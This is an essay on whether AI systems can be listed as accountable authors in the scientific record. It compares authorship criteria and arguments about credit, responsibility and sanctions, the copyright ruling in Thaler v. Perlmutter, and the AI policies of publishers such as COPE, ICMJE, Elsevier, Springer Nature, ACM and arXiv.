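# AI systems as accountable authors in the scientific record

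## What an author's name does in the scientific record

The byline of a scientific paper is the list of authors' names beneath its title. Other researchers use it to learn who did the work, and editors or doubtful readers use it to find whom to ask about it. Until recently, everyone could assume the names belonged to people. AI systems now produce research good enough to publish, but most publishers still don't allow them to be listed as authors. COPE (2023), the Committee on Publication Ethics, a membership body whose guidance many journals adopt, gave the usual reason: an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the work.

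A byline gives credit and assigns accountability. Credit is recognition for contributing to a work, and researchers' careers depend heavily on it. Accountability means that others can ask each listed person to explain, correct or withdraw the work, and that each bears consequences if it is wrong. A novelist's name mostly gives credit. The 2026 paper *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* traces the literary idea of an author to individual labour and originality, and adds responsibility as a requirement in non-fiction. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, expects all of a paper's authors to know that it is being published and to take equal responsibility for it.

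One name can usually show both who gets credit for a paper and who answers for it, because the person who ran an analysis is also the person best able to explain it, and has a reputation to lose. Even among human authors, credit and accountability are sometimes separated. An honorary author takes credit without having contributed much, and a ghost author contributes without appearing on the byline. *Authorship and contributorship*, a policy of the medical publisher BMJ, covers researchers who die before publication. They can stay on the byline for work they directly contributed to, but cannot hold any role that involves answering for the paper. The living authors take over those roles.

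### Who counts as an author

Many journals follow the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, part of the *Recommendations* (2026) that the committee last updated in January, an author is someone who has done all four of these things:

1. contributed substantially to the work's conception or design, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
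2. drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content;
3. given final approval to the version for publication;
4. agreed to be accountable for every aspect of the work, and so to see that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation and an answer.

The first condition is mainly about credit and the fourth is about accountability. The second and third make the fourth fair, since nobody should have to answer for a text they never worked on or approved. People who meet only some of the conditions belong in the acknowledgements. ICMJE also says that anyone who meets the first condition should get the chance to meet the second and third, so that a senior colleague cannot keep a junior one off the byline by never showing them the draft.

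Journals do not normally check who qualifies as an author. ICMJE leaves that decision to the authors and refers disputes they cannot settle to the institution where the work was done. A byline is therefore a declaration by the people it names, and editors mostly take it on trust. But the Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* notes that honorary authors who do not meet the ICMJE criteria often appear on papers, and describes the criteria as not always practical across disciplines.

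Some people on the author list have particular duties. The corresponding author deals with the journal during submission and review, and should stay available after publication to respond to criticism and requests for data. The guarantor has a heavier duty. BMJ requires every paper to name a guarantor who could see the data, had control over whether to publish, and takes full responsibility for the finished work, for how the study was run, or for both. One person may hold both roles. Customs also differ between fields. Schroter and co-authors (2020) observe that in psychology the first author assumes responsibility for the publication and handles later inquiries.

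Many journals use CRediT, a list of 14 contributor roles such as conceptualization, data curation and formal analysis, to record what each person did, since a byline doesn't show this. NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)* presents the list, which became an American national standard in 2022, as a complement to authorship. A publisher can write the roles into a paper's metadata, the structured description that computers read. IOP Publishing's *CRediT* specification gives every role its own identifier and lets the publisher mark a contribution as lead, equal or supporting. CRediT sets no threshold for authorship, and none of its roles consists of answering for the work, so accountability still rests with the people in the byline and the guarantor.

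### How AI separates credit from accountability

*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) explains why AI disturbs this arrangement. On traditional theories of blame, people can be at fault for a bad outcome they never intended if they were reckless or negligent. They deserve credit for a good outcome only if they put in effort, showed some talent or made a sacrifice. Suppose a researcher publishes text from a language model after very little work. The researcher is to blame for any error that a careful reader would have caught, but earns little credit for any good idea in the text.

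Porsdam Mann and colleagues also applied the ICMJE conditions to language models. They thought a model could arguably meet the first two, by contributing to design or analysis and by drafting. For the third, someone could elicit a form of approval from the model, but not the kind that lets others hold a researcher to account. The model could not meet the fourth, accountability for the work. So when a system produces most of a paper, it cannot answer for the result, and the person who must may have done little of the work. In *Project Rachel* (2025), an experiment in publishing AI-written papers under an invented scholar's name, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal write that under current policies AI may assist but cannot be an author, even if it does 99% of the work.

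How much credit a researcher keeps when an AI system contributes depends partly on what credit is for. Porsdam Mann and colleagues treat credit as something people deserve. On that view, a researcher who chose a good question and checked every result has shown skill, so they deserve less credit than before but still some. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) instead treats credit as a record of who or what caused an intellectual contribution. Leaving out the system would then falsify the history of a discovery, whether or not software can deserve anything. In practice, the two views lead to similar advice, which is to acknowledge what the system did and keep people accountable for the paper.

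### The path of a paper

Suppose a hydrologist, a statistician and a doctoral student write a paper on flood forecasting. The hydrologist submits it to a journal and states who the authors are by entering each person's name, email address and institution in an online form. BMJ takes the published names from this form, not from the manuscript file, and sends every listed author an email confirming the submission. Peer reviewers then assess the paper, and an editor decides whether to publish it. The three authors might also post it on a preprint server such as arXiv, which makes it public before peer review or without it.

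When the paper is published, it receives a DOI, a persistent identifier that links to wherever the work is held. Journals and repositories register DOIs through agencies, chiefly Crossref and DataCite, and submit the paper's title, contributors, dates, funding and links to related works as metadata. If the authors later correct the paper, the metadata can also include a notice of the correction.

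The statistician has a common surname, so an ORCID iD helps. This free 16-character identifier, which researchers register for themselves, links the paper to this statistician's record rather than to that of someone with the same name. It does not show whether the forecasts are any good, a limit that early-career geoscientists spelled out in their open letter *The Human Guarantee* (2026).

Next the paper enters an index, a searchable database through which most readers will find it. Curators choose what goes into some indexes, such as MEDLINE, which covers medical literature and lists as authors whichever names appear on the byline. Google Scholar, as Monperrus and colleagues describe, instead crawls public websites for files whose format, references and other features look like those of academic papers, so a document can enter it without having passed through a journal or a preprint server.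 Finally, another researcher cites the flood paper, and the citation adds to its authors' credit.

Most of these steps reuse the names from the previous step. The confirmation emails sent at submission come closest to checking that the authors exist and agreed to be listed, but they show only that somebody reads the mail at those addresses.

### From language correction to whole studies

AI can be used at almost any point along this path. *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), published by STM, an association of scholarly publishers, divides AI use into nine activities. The mildest is correcting the language, which STM considered unnecessary to disclose in its earlier guidelines. Others include translating a manuscript, drafting its text, suggesting references and plotting its data. The last is presenting content that an AI tool made up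 as original data, which STM recommended prohibiting in those guidelines. The classification covers only the manuscript and excludes AI use in the research itself, where the question of authorship becomes hard.

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, used a scale that covers the research as well as the writing. They organised a conference in October 2025 for papers with an AI system as the main author, and asked the human co-authors to grade the AI's share of four stages separately: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. Grade A meant at least 95% human contribution, B 50–95% human, C 50–95% AI, and D at least 95% AI.

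Of 253 complete submissions, 23.3% reported category D at every stage. Among the 48 accepted papers, the share was 14.9%. Bianchi and colleagues took this as a sign that people were more involved in the better work, but the difference amounts to about four papers, so the evidence is weak. The pattern across stages is more useful. People did more of the early work and the AI had more autonomy in analysis and writing, a difference that a single percentage for each paper would hide.

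Work involving AI is broadly either AI-assisted or AI-generated. Monperrus and colleagues call writing AI-assisted when people use tools to refine or expand their own ideas, and AI-generated when a system produces the substantive text with minimal human intervention. For a whole study, the classification depends on who produced the substance. If people carried out a study and an AI translated their report, the work is AI-assisted. An experiment that an AI devised, ran and interpreted is AI-generated, even if a person later rewrote every sentence of the paper.

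Some projects are close to the boundary between using an AI system as a tool and treating it as an author. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), the developers used their system to automate parts of a study on training neural networks, then verified the results thoroughly and edited the manuscript. The ALIFE 2026 conference accepted the paper as a main talk. The developers describe the system as a tool and say that the human authors remain responsible for the paper's methods and claims.

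In the most automated cases, an agent runs the whole study. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which proposes research ideas, discards those too close to existing literature, writes and runs the code for experiments, keeps notes on the results, and drafts and reviews the paper. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. People chose which outputs to submit but did not change them. One manuscript received an average reviewer score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop's standard for acceptance was fairly low. It accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged none of the three manuscripts good enough for the main conference.

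By September 2026 the standard was much higher. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave an autonomous agent from Google Cloud AI Research 107 problems from recent papers at top conferences, and it improved on the best human result in 86 of them. The paper reports that two automated reviewers rated the agent's papers above the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and at NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference, though they did not reach the level of papers chosen as conference spotlights. An audit re-ran the code behind the reported numbers and found that none of the 1,814 references were invented. Less than a year earlier, an automated check had flagged suspect references in more than half of the submissions to Agents4Science.

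Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, report that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

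A researcher with a finished AI-generated paper must decide whose names go on it and who will answer for it. The editor must judge whether those people can answer for it. A repository manager must decide what to accept and what to put in the metadata. A reader may later find the paper through a search, with a tidy byline, an ORCID iD and a DOI, and will want to know whether there is anyone to contact if a number looks wrong.

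## Testing whether an AI system can be held accountable

Besides the inability to take responsibility, COPE gave a second ground for keeping AI tools off the byline. A tool is not a legal entity, so in COPE's view it can neither declare conflicts of interest nor manage copyright and licences. COPE left some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. An author must be able to take responsibility for the submitted work.
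2. An AI tool cannot take responsibility for it.
3. An author must also be able to declare conflicts of interest and manage copyright and licences.
4. Only a legal entity can do these things, and an AI tool is not one.
5. An AI tool therefore cannot be an author.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and either ground alone would be enough. The premises are harder to judge, because "taking responsibility" covers several abilities and current AI systems have some of them. Suppose an AI agent, rather than three researchers, had produced most of the flood-forecasting paper, and a reader doubts one of its numbers.

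### Explaining, correcting and staying reachable

An AI system could probably explain its paper well. Boris Steipe, in Sentient Syllabus' *Silicone Coauthors*, wrote in January 2023 that an AI system would generally have no trouble defending its own part of a paper. Steipe expected mixed results when it defended a whole paper, though not obviously worse than people's. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, wrote in July 2026 that language models were often already pretty good at explaining the ideas in AI-generated proofs.

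Questions about what happened during the study are harder. For example, a reader might ask whether the agent dropped three river gauges before or after it saw the results. A person who did the analysis may remember, but a language model in a new session has no record of the original run unless someone saved the logs and supplies them. Without the logs, the model can only infer a likely answer from the paper, which the reader could do too. Good record-keeping mostly fixes this technical problem, but it also lets people read the logs themselves, so the reader depends less on the model.

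An agent can also find an error and draft a correction, but people control the three things it needs to get the correction published: an email account, permission from its operator and an editor's willingness to act on its message.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an AI model called Astra. In the summer of 2026, mathematicians told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that two of the proofs used ideas from earlier papers without properly citing them. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that one of them, about packing balls in high-dimensional space, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper that Miller had co-written. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best with the attributions and mainly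 blamed the company's publicity. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the results' correctness and would make small updates to the paper. Astra could perhaps have written the missing citations, but the complaint gave only OpenAI a reason to add them.

A reader may question a study ten years after it is published, and by then the developer may have retired the model. Steipe's essay acknowledges help from "ChatGPT (version 2023-01-09)", but anyone who opens ChatGPT today gets a different model under the same name. A developer could archive a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and restart it on request, so the obstacle is technical and financial. However, a restarted copy would have no more information about the study than any other copy that ran alongside the one used for it, so the reader would learn more from the saved logs.

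### Declaring interests, signing and consenting

COPE treats the declaration of conflicts of interest as a legal problem, which seems wrong. A 16-year-old who publishes in a student journal can say who paid for the project, regardless of which contracts they can legally sign. An AI system can also print "none declared", but the interests that matter are mostly its developer's. If a model compares its maker's products with a competitor's, readers need to know about that commercial interest and anything in the training that could have favoured one side. The model may not have this information, but people at the company might, and they can face consequences for hiding it.

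An AI system cannot legally sign a licence. Transferring copyright in the United States requires the owner's signature, and the D.C. Circuit observed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a machine-generated picture, that machines lack the legal capacity to sign. A legislature could change this. Being unable to sign is also a weak reason to deny anyone authorship, because a co-author or an employer who holds the rights can sign instead.

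COPE's statement does not mention consent, but *Energy and Environmental Science* includes it among the things an AI tool cannot give, in a policy that *Bibliometric Analysis of Publisher and Journal Instructions to Authors on Generative-AI* (2023) reproduces. When Steipe asked ChatGPT to co-author a manuscript, it refused. Steipe then asked for a table of co-authors that included ChatGPT, with a column showing whether each agreed, and ChatGPT entered "I do" in that column. Steipe argues that willingness to contribute already implies consent. But an answer that changes with the wording of the request reflects the person asking and is not evidence of a settled wish to publish. A newer model might answer more consistently because its developer trained it to, but its answer would then reflect the developer's preference. Consent also protects people from having their names attached to work they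 reject, and it could protect an AI system in this way only if the system had interests that publication could harm.

### Bearing a sanction

A sanction makes someone worse off because of what they did. The philosophy journal *Ethics* may ban people who break its AI rules from submitting or reviewing papers, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025). A ban would hurt a philosopher who needs publications to get a job, but not a language model, which has no career and whose operator could use another model for the next paper. In a comment on *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post by the mathematician Michael Harris on Silicon Reckoner, a reader argued that accountability is meaningful only if it can make a difference, and that it currently can't make any difference to software running on a server.

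Developers can retrain a model or shut it down, but this is maintenance rather than punishment without some finding that the model is sentient and responsible. Retraining does change later behaviour, which is one purpose of sanctions, but a laboratory also recalibrates a faulty instrument, and nobody thinks of that as punishment. People decide to retrain the model and pay for it, and the model, as far as anyone knows, loses nothing that matters to it. Another commenter on Harris's blog, Silicon Reckoner, imagined a court jailing a future model by confining it to a sandbox, or executing it by erasing it, but only after establishing that the model was sentient and responsible.

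Blame is also hard to establish. In May 2026 the mathematician Wood told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that an AI-generated proof had failed to credit very similar ideas in the literature. Wood said a human who knew of those results and left them out would be guilty of professional malpractice. The charge therefore depends on what the author knew. It is unclear what it means for a model to have known a paper that may have been in its training data.

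Neither better memory nor a new law would make a system capable of bearing a sanction, because a sanction requires someone who can be worse off. This failure need not be permanent. The D.C. Circuit noted that machines do not respond to economic incentives, but allowed that people might one day build creative non-humans that do. Steipe asks what would happen if the next model did satisfy the accountability requirement, and suggests that if you are uncomfortable with the idea that it should then become an author, accountability may not have been your real reason for excluding it. The best answer is to accept that consequence, because a system that others could question, and that had something to lose, would meet the condition that today's systems fail. Robert Pennock leaves the same possibility open in the subtitle of *AI and Responsible Authorship*, "Why my chatbot is not (yet) a coauthor".

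### Human authors who cannot answer for a paper

Steipe also points out that human authors can fail some of these tests. Some are dead when their paper appears, some must stay anonymous to escape an authoritarian regime, and some belong to a consortium in which individual responsibility is unclear.

Dead authors cannot explain a paper, correct it or suffer a ban. Like BMJ, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) still lets them stay on the byline, if they met its criteria for authorship and their estate or next of kin agrees. This exception is for people who can no longer answer for their work, so it does not support listing a contributor who never could. Anonymity is a smaller problem. ACM accepts pen names as long as it has accurate contact details, so the publisher can find an author whom readers may not be able to identify.

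The exception for the dead shows that a byline can include someone who cannot answer for the paper, as long as others can. A commenter on Harris's post used a similar argument to propose that ACM let people list an AI system as a co-author without responsibility, since the paper's human authors must already answer for everything in it. This would do little harm to accountability if everyone understood the arrangement, but a reader who saw five names would no longer know which of them could reply. An acknowledgement could credit the system without that confusion. The proposal also requires at least one human author, so it does not support a paper by an AI alone.

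Large collaborations are a more serious problem for COPE. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems cannot answer for papers, but denies that authors have to. Levy argues that in much medical research, nobody understands the overall argument and every component well enough to vouch for the whole paper. One author may know only the data analysis, and another may have worked at a single site of a large trial. Some sciences also rely on models that developed over many years in ways nobody can now retrace. Many current authors don't qualify if accountability means being able to vouch for all of a paper. Levy thinks it would be too weak to require only that authors be able to have questions investigated, because a research coordinator who had no part in the research could do that.

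Levy sees three ways out:

- Journals could drop accountability as a condition of authorship, in which case some AI systems may already qualify.
- They could enforce it strictly and give many current authors a lesser status, "authorship-lite". Some papers would then have no authors at all.
- They could require each author to answer only for their own contribution.

AI systems would still fail under the last option, as Levy acknowledges, because they cannot take responsibility even for their own part.

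Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied that this last option is the correct reading of the ICMJE rule. As Pär Segerdahl summarises their view on The Ethics Blog, authors answer for the parts they are competent to judge. If they suspect a problem elsewhere, they must raise it and help to get it investigated, both during the study and after publication. This reading also deals with Levy's example of a research coordinator who could arrange an investigation but contributed nothing to the research. Segerdahl also doubts that ChatGPT contributes intellectually at all, since it cannot critically assess its own ideas. That argument is much less convincing now that agents test their hypotheses and discard the ones that fail.

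Helgesson and Bülow's answer works when each part of a paper belongs to a person. But an AI system may produce nearly all of a paper, and then nobody is accountable for the substance unless a person agrees to be. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026), who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, proposes that journals require a named guarantor who vouches for the claims and sources and accepts professional consequences if they are false. Journals would stop investigating who wrote a manuscript, which they cannot reliably find out. On this view, a person becomes accountable for a paper by submitting it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

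A guarantor may not understand the work well enough to answer for it. Schuklenk expects guarantors to have reviewed and fact-checked the manuscript, but signing it does not enable anyone to find a mistake in 250 pages of mathematics. A guarantor who doesn't understand the work can be sanctioned but cannot explain it, so the explanation would have to come from the AI system, its logs or an outside expert. Having such a guarantor could still be better than having nobody, since they would have a reason to seek an explanation.

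### Legal personality and copyright

Organisations can sometimes be accountable even though they have no body or mind of their own. A company can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits because the law gives it legal personality. A legislature could in principle give an AI system the same status, and the system could then sign a licence.

Giving an AI system legal personality would not mean that anyone could sanction it. A fine changes what a company does because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. A fine on an AI system with its own bank account would only reduce the balance, unless people owned the system and so bore the loss. Legal personality could even weaken accountability if a developer let a system with few assets take the blame. An organisation that takes responsibility for its system's work is more useful to the reader, as OpenAI's response over Astra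 showed. But ACM does not currently accept collective authors, so to publish the results there, the company would have to name people who met the criteria.

The main American ruling on AI and authorship concerns copyright. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", naming software called the Creativity Machine as its only author and himself as its owner. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created it. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author.

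The judges based this on the act as a whole. Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation and usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. Wherever the act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors of their employees' work. The court answered that the act only lets an employer be "considered the author" of something a human made first.

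The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, or how much AI a person can use and still be the author. It also did not decide whether Thaler could have claimed authorship for building and using the machine, because he had given up that argument earlier in the case. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The ruling stands, but the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) that the Supreme Court could still take up the human authorship requirement in a future case.

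This settles little about scientific bylines. Copyright determines who may control the copying of a text, and it does not cover the finding that the text reports. Researchers still have to answer for their data when they have transferred their copyright to a publisher or when their papers are in the public domain. As an example of authorship without ownership, the D.C. Circuit noted that copyright protected books by married American women in the nineteenth century, even though the law barred those women from owning the copyrights. If Congress allowed machines to own copyrights, the agent behind the flood paper could license its text, but a reader questioning a doubtful number would be no better off.

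### The case for naming the system

The best argument for AI authorship is honesty about who did the work. Monperrus and colleagues accept that AI systems cannot bear professional consequences, but they object to leaving the main contributor off the byline. They compare hidden AI authorship to ghostwriting, since both mislead readers about where the ideas came from. OpenAI took a similar position on Astra's results in a statement that Harris reproduces, arguing that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent the system's contribution. The company therefore credited the mathematical arguments to the system and took responsibility for their correctness itself.

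Ghostwriting is wrong because it conceals who wrote the text. *Redefining plagiarism in the age of AI*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, allows two ethical ways to use a ghostwriter, human or machine: make it an author, or name it and declare what it wrote. Its writer sees no accepted way to make an AI system an author and concludes that there is no clean way to have a machine write your paper. But the second option remains available, since a paper can state that a named system produced the proof.

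Even with disclosure, the only person named may get credit for work they hardly did, because hiring committees count bylines. In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) partly defend that credit by comparing people who use language models to senior authors. The comparison is most convincing when the person directed the research and checked it. Schuklenk would leave funders and hiring committees to work out who deserves credit. The ghostwriting argument therefore supports a strong duty to disclose, but it doesn't show that the contributor belongs on a list of people who must answer for the paper.

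Moffatt and Hall (2024) argue in *Is AI my co-author?* that the problems with AI authorship go beyond responsibility. They say that AI tools do not write in a meaningful sense and have no persistent identity, and that accepting them as authors would harm an academic world that is already too competitive. Systems now write papers that pass peer review, so the first claim has become hard to maintain unless "meaningful" requires an intention to communicate. The claim about identity is stronger, because several copies of a model may work on one paper and a later version may keep the model's name, so it would be unclear which of them was the author.

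Gowers raises a different challenge by imagining AI systems that read the literature, choose their own problems and solve them, with software converting each proof into a form a computer can check. Gowers argues that because there would be no serious doubt that the results were correct, a human would have nothing left to take credit or responsibility for. Current practice in parts of mathematics is close to this. Gowers recently used an AI system to formalise a complicated paper without knowing Lean, the proof-checking language it used.

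A formal check removes much of the need for someone to vouch for a proof, but it does not show that the formal statement matches the paper's claim in English, or that the paper credits earlier work. The complaints about Astra concerned a problem with attribution that no proof checker would have caught. Most sciences have no comparable check, since a computer cannot prove that a river gauge was working. Gowers's argument does not really lead to AI authorship, because Gowers suggests that theorems might come to have no owners, much as most stars have no names, and that the people who explain AI-generated results to other mathematicians should receive most of the credit.

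### A political decision

These arguments all assume that authorship has conditions which an AI system either meets or does not. Harris questions that assumption in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (Silicon Reckoner). The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, affirms that authors are human. Harris agrees, but calls this a political decision that expresses a community's values and denies that it can be deduced from the concept of an author. The philosopher Michel Foucault argued that the idea of an author has a history and could disappear. Harris also draws on the historian Peter Galison's account of large physics experiments, which had to make up their own rules for authorship. In 1988 the team behind the SLD detector at Stanford decided to list all its physicists as authors on its physics papers, and to include the engineers on the first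 one. A 1994 policy at DØ, a detector at Fermilab, required authors to contribute twelve hours a week, a number nobody could have derived from the meaning of the word "author".

The strongest reply came from a commenter on Harris's blog, who argued that some concepts have established meanings that we cannot change by decree. Nobody had applied the word "fall" to robots before robots existed, yet whether a robot can fall is not a political question. Similarly, the commenter argued, if a system proves a theorem and writes an original paper, it may be illogical to deny that it is the author. The commenter also accused Harris of inconsistency. Harris had argued that only something that intends to be an author should count as one, which would exclude a pile of blocks that fell and happened to spell out a proof. That looks like a rational argument about a question that Harris says reason cannot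 settle. Harris replied that there was no contradiction in reporting how others had analysed the term and then adding a personal view.

"Author" can mean whoever produced a work or whoever a journal lists as its author. Whether an AI system produced a proof is a question of fact. Being listed as an author is a status with duties attached, and journals can choose whom to give it to. That choice should depend on what the byline is for. A journal that uses its byline to tell readers who will answer for a paper has good reason to leave out current AI systems, because they cannot bear a sanction. A journal that used its byline to record where the ideas came from could consistently include them, but it would have to name someone who answers for the paper elsewhere in the publication.

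## Finding out which venues accept an AI author

A researcher who wants to name an AI system as an author can send the paper to very few venues. COPE, ICMJE and the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) advise journals against accepting AI authors. Springer Nature, Elsevier, the *Science* family of journals, ACM, the American Mathematical Society (AMS) and arXiv forbid them. The exceptions are a few venues that researchers have built for AI-generated work.

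The established venues disagree much more about what authors must disclose, so a researcher can follow one publisher's rules and still break another's. Some venues rewrote their rules in 2026.

### How the bans began

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and publishers began to respond in January. The *Science* journals were the strictest. They treated a breach of their new AI rules as scientific misconduct, no different from plagiarism or altered images, according to *ChatGPT can't be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say* in Becker's Hospital Review. Springer Nature and Elsevier also refused to list ChatGPT as an author, but they let researchers use it if they said how they used it.

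arXiv announced its ban on 31 January 2023. In the announcement, which UKSG (2023), an association of librarians and publishers, reposted, arXiv added a practical reason to the usual one about responsibility: a program cannot agree to the server's terms and conditions. COPE published its statement two weeks later, joining WAME and the JAMA Network of medical journals. The AMS then adopted COPE's wording as its own policy, AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In April, ACM (2023) limited authorship to identifiable human beings. SIGCHI's *ACM Publications Policy*, guidance for ACM's conferences on human-computer interaction, gives "sentient landscape" as an example of an author this excludes. ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* rules out generative AI tools as authors under any conditions.

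On 16 November 2023, *Science* relaxed its ban on AI-written text but kept its ban on AI authors. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reported that authors could include AI-written text if they disclosed it. The editors described their earlier position as very restrictive and said they had been waiting to see which uses scientists would accept.

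The next large changes came in 2026. ACM stopped asking authors to disclose AI help with writing, as *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) reported in June. Springer Nature, by contrast, began asking authors to declare even copy-editing by AI. Elsevier published more detailed rules, which Zhang (2026) explained in August in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*. None of these changes allowed AI systems to be listed as authors.

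### The rules side by side

Springer Nature's rules appear in its *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*, and Elsevier's in its *Generative AI policies for journals*. ICMJE's are in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a new part of its *Recommendations*. The table's entry for WAME's disclosure rule comes from a compilation, *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*. COPE had not revised its statement by November 2025. The dates show when each body issued its rule or, for Springer Nature, when the rule was last known to be in force.

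| Body | Can AI be an author? | What authors must disclose, and where | What is exempt | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE, February 2023 | No | The tool and how they used it for writing, images, or collecting and analysing data, in Methods or a similar section | Nothing listed | The authors, including for parts an AI produced |
| ICMJE, January 2026 | No | Any AI use in producing the work, in the cover letter and the relevant section of the paper | Nothing listed, though ICMJE regards AI spelling and grammar correction as generally acceptable | The human authors |
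| WAME, 2023 | No | The chatbot's name, version, model and source, and how they queried it, in the paper | Nothing listed | The human authors |
| Springer Nature, November 2026 | No | Research use in Methods; manuscript preparation in an AI Use Declaration at the end | Nothing listed for text; authors should declare AI copy-editing | The human authors |
| Elsevier, August 2026 | No | Manuscript preparation in a separate declaration; research use in Methods; AI images in the caption too | Basic grammar, spelling and punctuation checks; assistive technology for disabled authors | Every co-author |
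| *Science*, November 2023 | No | AI use in the cover letter and acknowledgements; the full prompt, tool and version in Methods | Nothing reported | The authors |
| ACM, 2026 | No | AI use in the research, such as data, code, analysis and figures | AI help with writing | All named authors, for the whole work |
| AMS, 2023 | No | As COPE | As COPE | As COPE |
| arXiv, January 2023 | No | Significant use of generative AI, in the paper, by the standards of the field | Use that is not significant | Each author individually, for all the contents |

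All nine hold people responsible for whatever an AI contributes, but they define that responsibility slightly differently. Suppose a chatbot put an invented reference into the doctoral student's part of the flood-forecasting paper, and neither of the other two authors noticed. Under arXiv's rule, the hydrologist is as fully responsible for the reference as the student. Elsevier makes each co-author accountable for making sure someone investigates and resolves questions about any part of the work, which the hydrologist could do without having checked the reference beforehand. ACM requires all authors to accept responsibility but warns that it may not hold them equally accountable. These differences matter more when an AI did most of the work, because there may be no author who looked closely at the part that turns out to be wrong.

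### Where the disclosure rules conflict

The clearest conflict is over AI help with writing. Suppose the student had a chatbot redraft the introduction, and the three authors sent the paper to an ACM conference. Under ACM's 2026 rule, they would not have to disclose the chatbot's help. If they later extended the paper for an Elsevier journal and kept the same introduction, they would have to add a declaration, because Elsevier requires one when a tool makes substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation.

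ACM's rule also differs from COPE's, although ACM is a COPE member and based its definition of authorship partly on COPE's. COPE wants authors to disclose any use of AI in writing a manuscript. The two bodies agree on who can be an author but disagree on what authors should tell readers about the drafting. ACM's position is reasonable if disclosure is meant to help readers judge the results, since a badly worded introduction doesn't make a forecast wrong. It is less helpful to readers who want to know who worked out the paper's argument, because drafting and reasoning are often hard to separate.

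Publishers also differ on whether authors should declare AI language correction. Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation. In March 2026, Springer Nature's earlier page, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, told authors they did not need to declare AI-assisted copy-editing, but by November its guidance told them they should. The newer guidance is not entirely consistent. It puts polishing the language in its lowest risk category, where it describes disclosure as something that builds trust, but its questions and answers tell authors to declare copy-editing. Declaring it satisfies both passages.

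ICMJE accepts using AI to correct spelling and grammar, but it also tells editors to ask authors about AI use and authors to answer. An author who has read only that grammar correction is acceptable may wrongly leave out the disclosure.

Publishers also differ on whether authors should disclose AI translation. ACM exempted translation software from disclosure in its 2023 policy. Elsevier asks authors to disclose AI translation and to have someone who knows both languages and the science check it.

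Publishers also require different amounts of detail. Elsevier's model declaration includes the tool, the reason for using it, and an assurance that the authors reviewed the output and take full responsibility. *Science* asked for the full prompt. Springer Nature, in one part of its guidance, asks for tool versions, dates of use, prompts and how much the AI contributed. A researcher who noted only the chatbot's name could complete Elsevier's declaration, but would have trouble reconstructing the rest months later for a different publisher. Elsevier also advises authors to keep prompts, outputs and evidence of their own editing, because an editor may ask for them. It therefore makes sense to save these from the start, before choosing a journal.

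The right place for a disclosure also varies. COPE asks for all AI use, including help with writing, to be disclosed in Methods or a similar section. Elsevier asks for AI use in the research to be described in Methods and AI use in preparing the manuscript to be disclosed in a separate statement. This difference is mostly a nuisance, since an editor can move a paragraph, but automated submission checks may look for a particular heading.

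Some venues disagree about which uses of AI to allow, and disclosure does not resolve these conflicts. Elsevier lets authors use AI to suggest sources if they check every one. According to *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (Cush, 2026), JAMA does not let AI generate references. JAMA also wants opinion pieces, letters and online comments to come from people. An author who used a chatbot to find references for a medical review could comply with Elsevier's rules but have to redo that work for JAMA.

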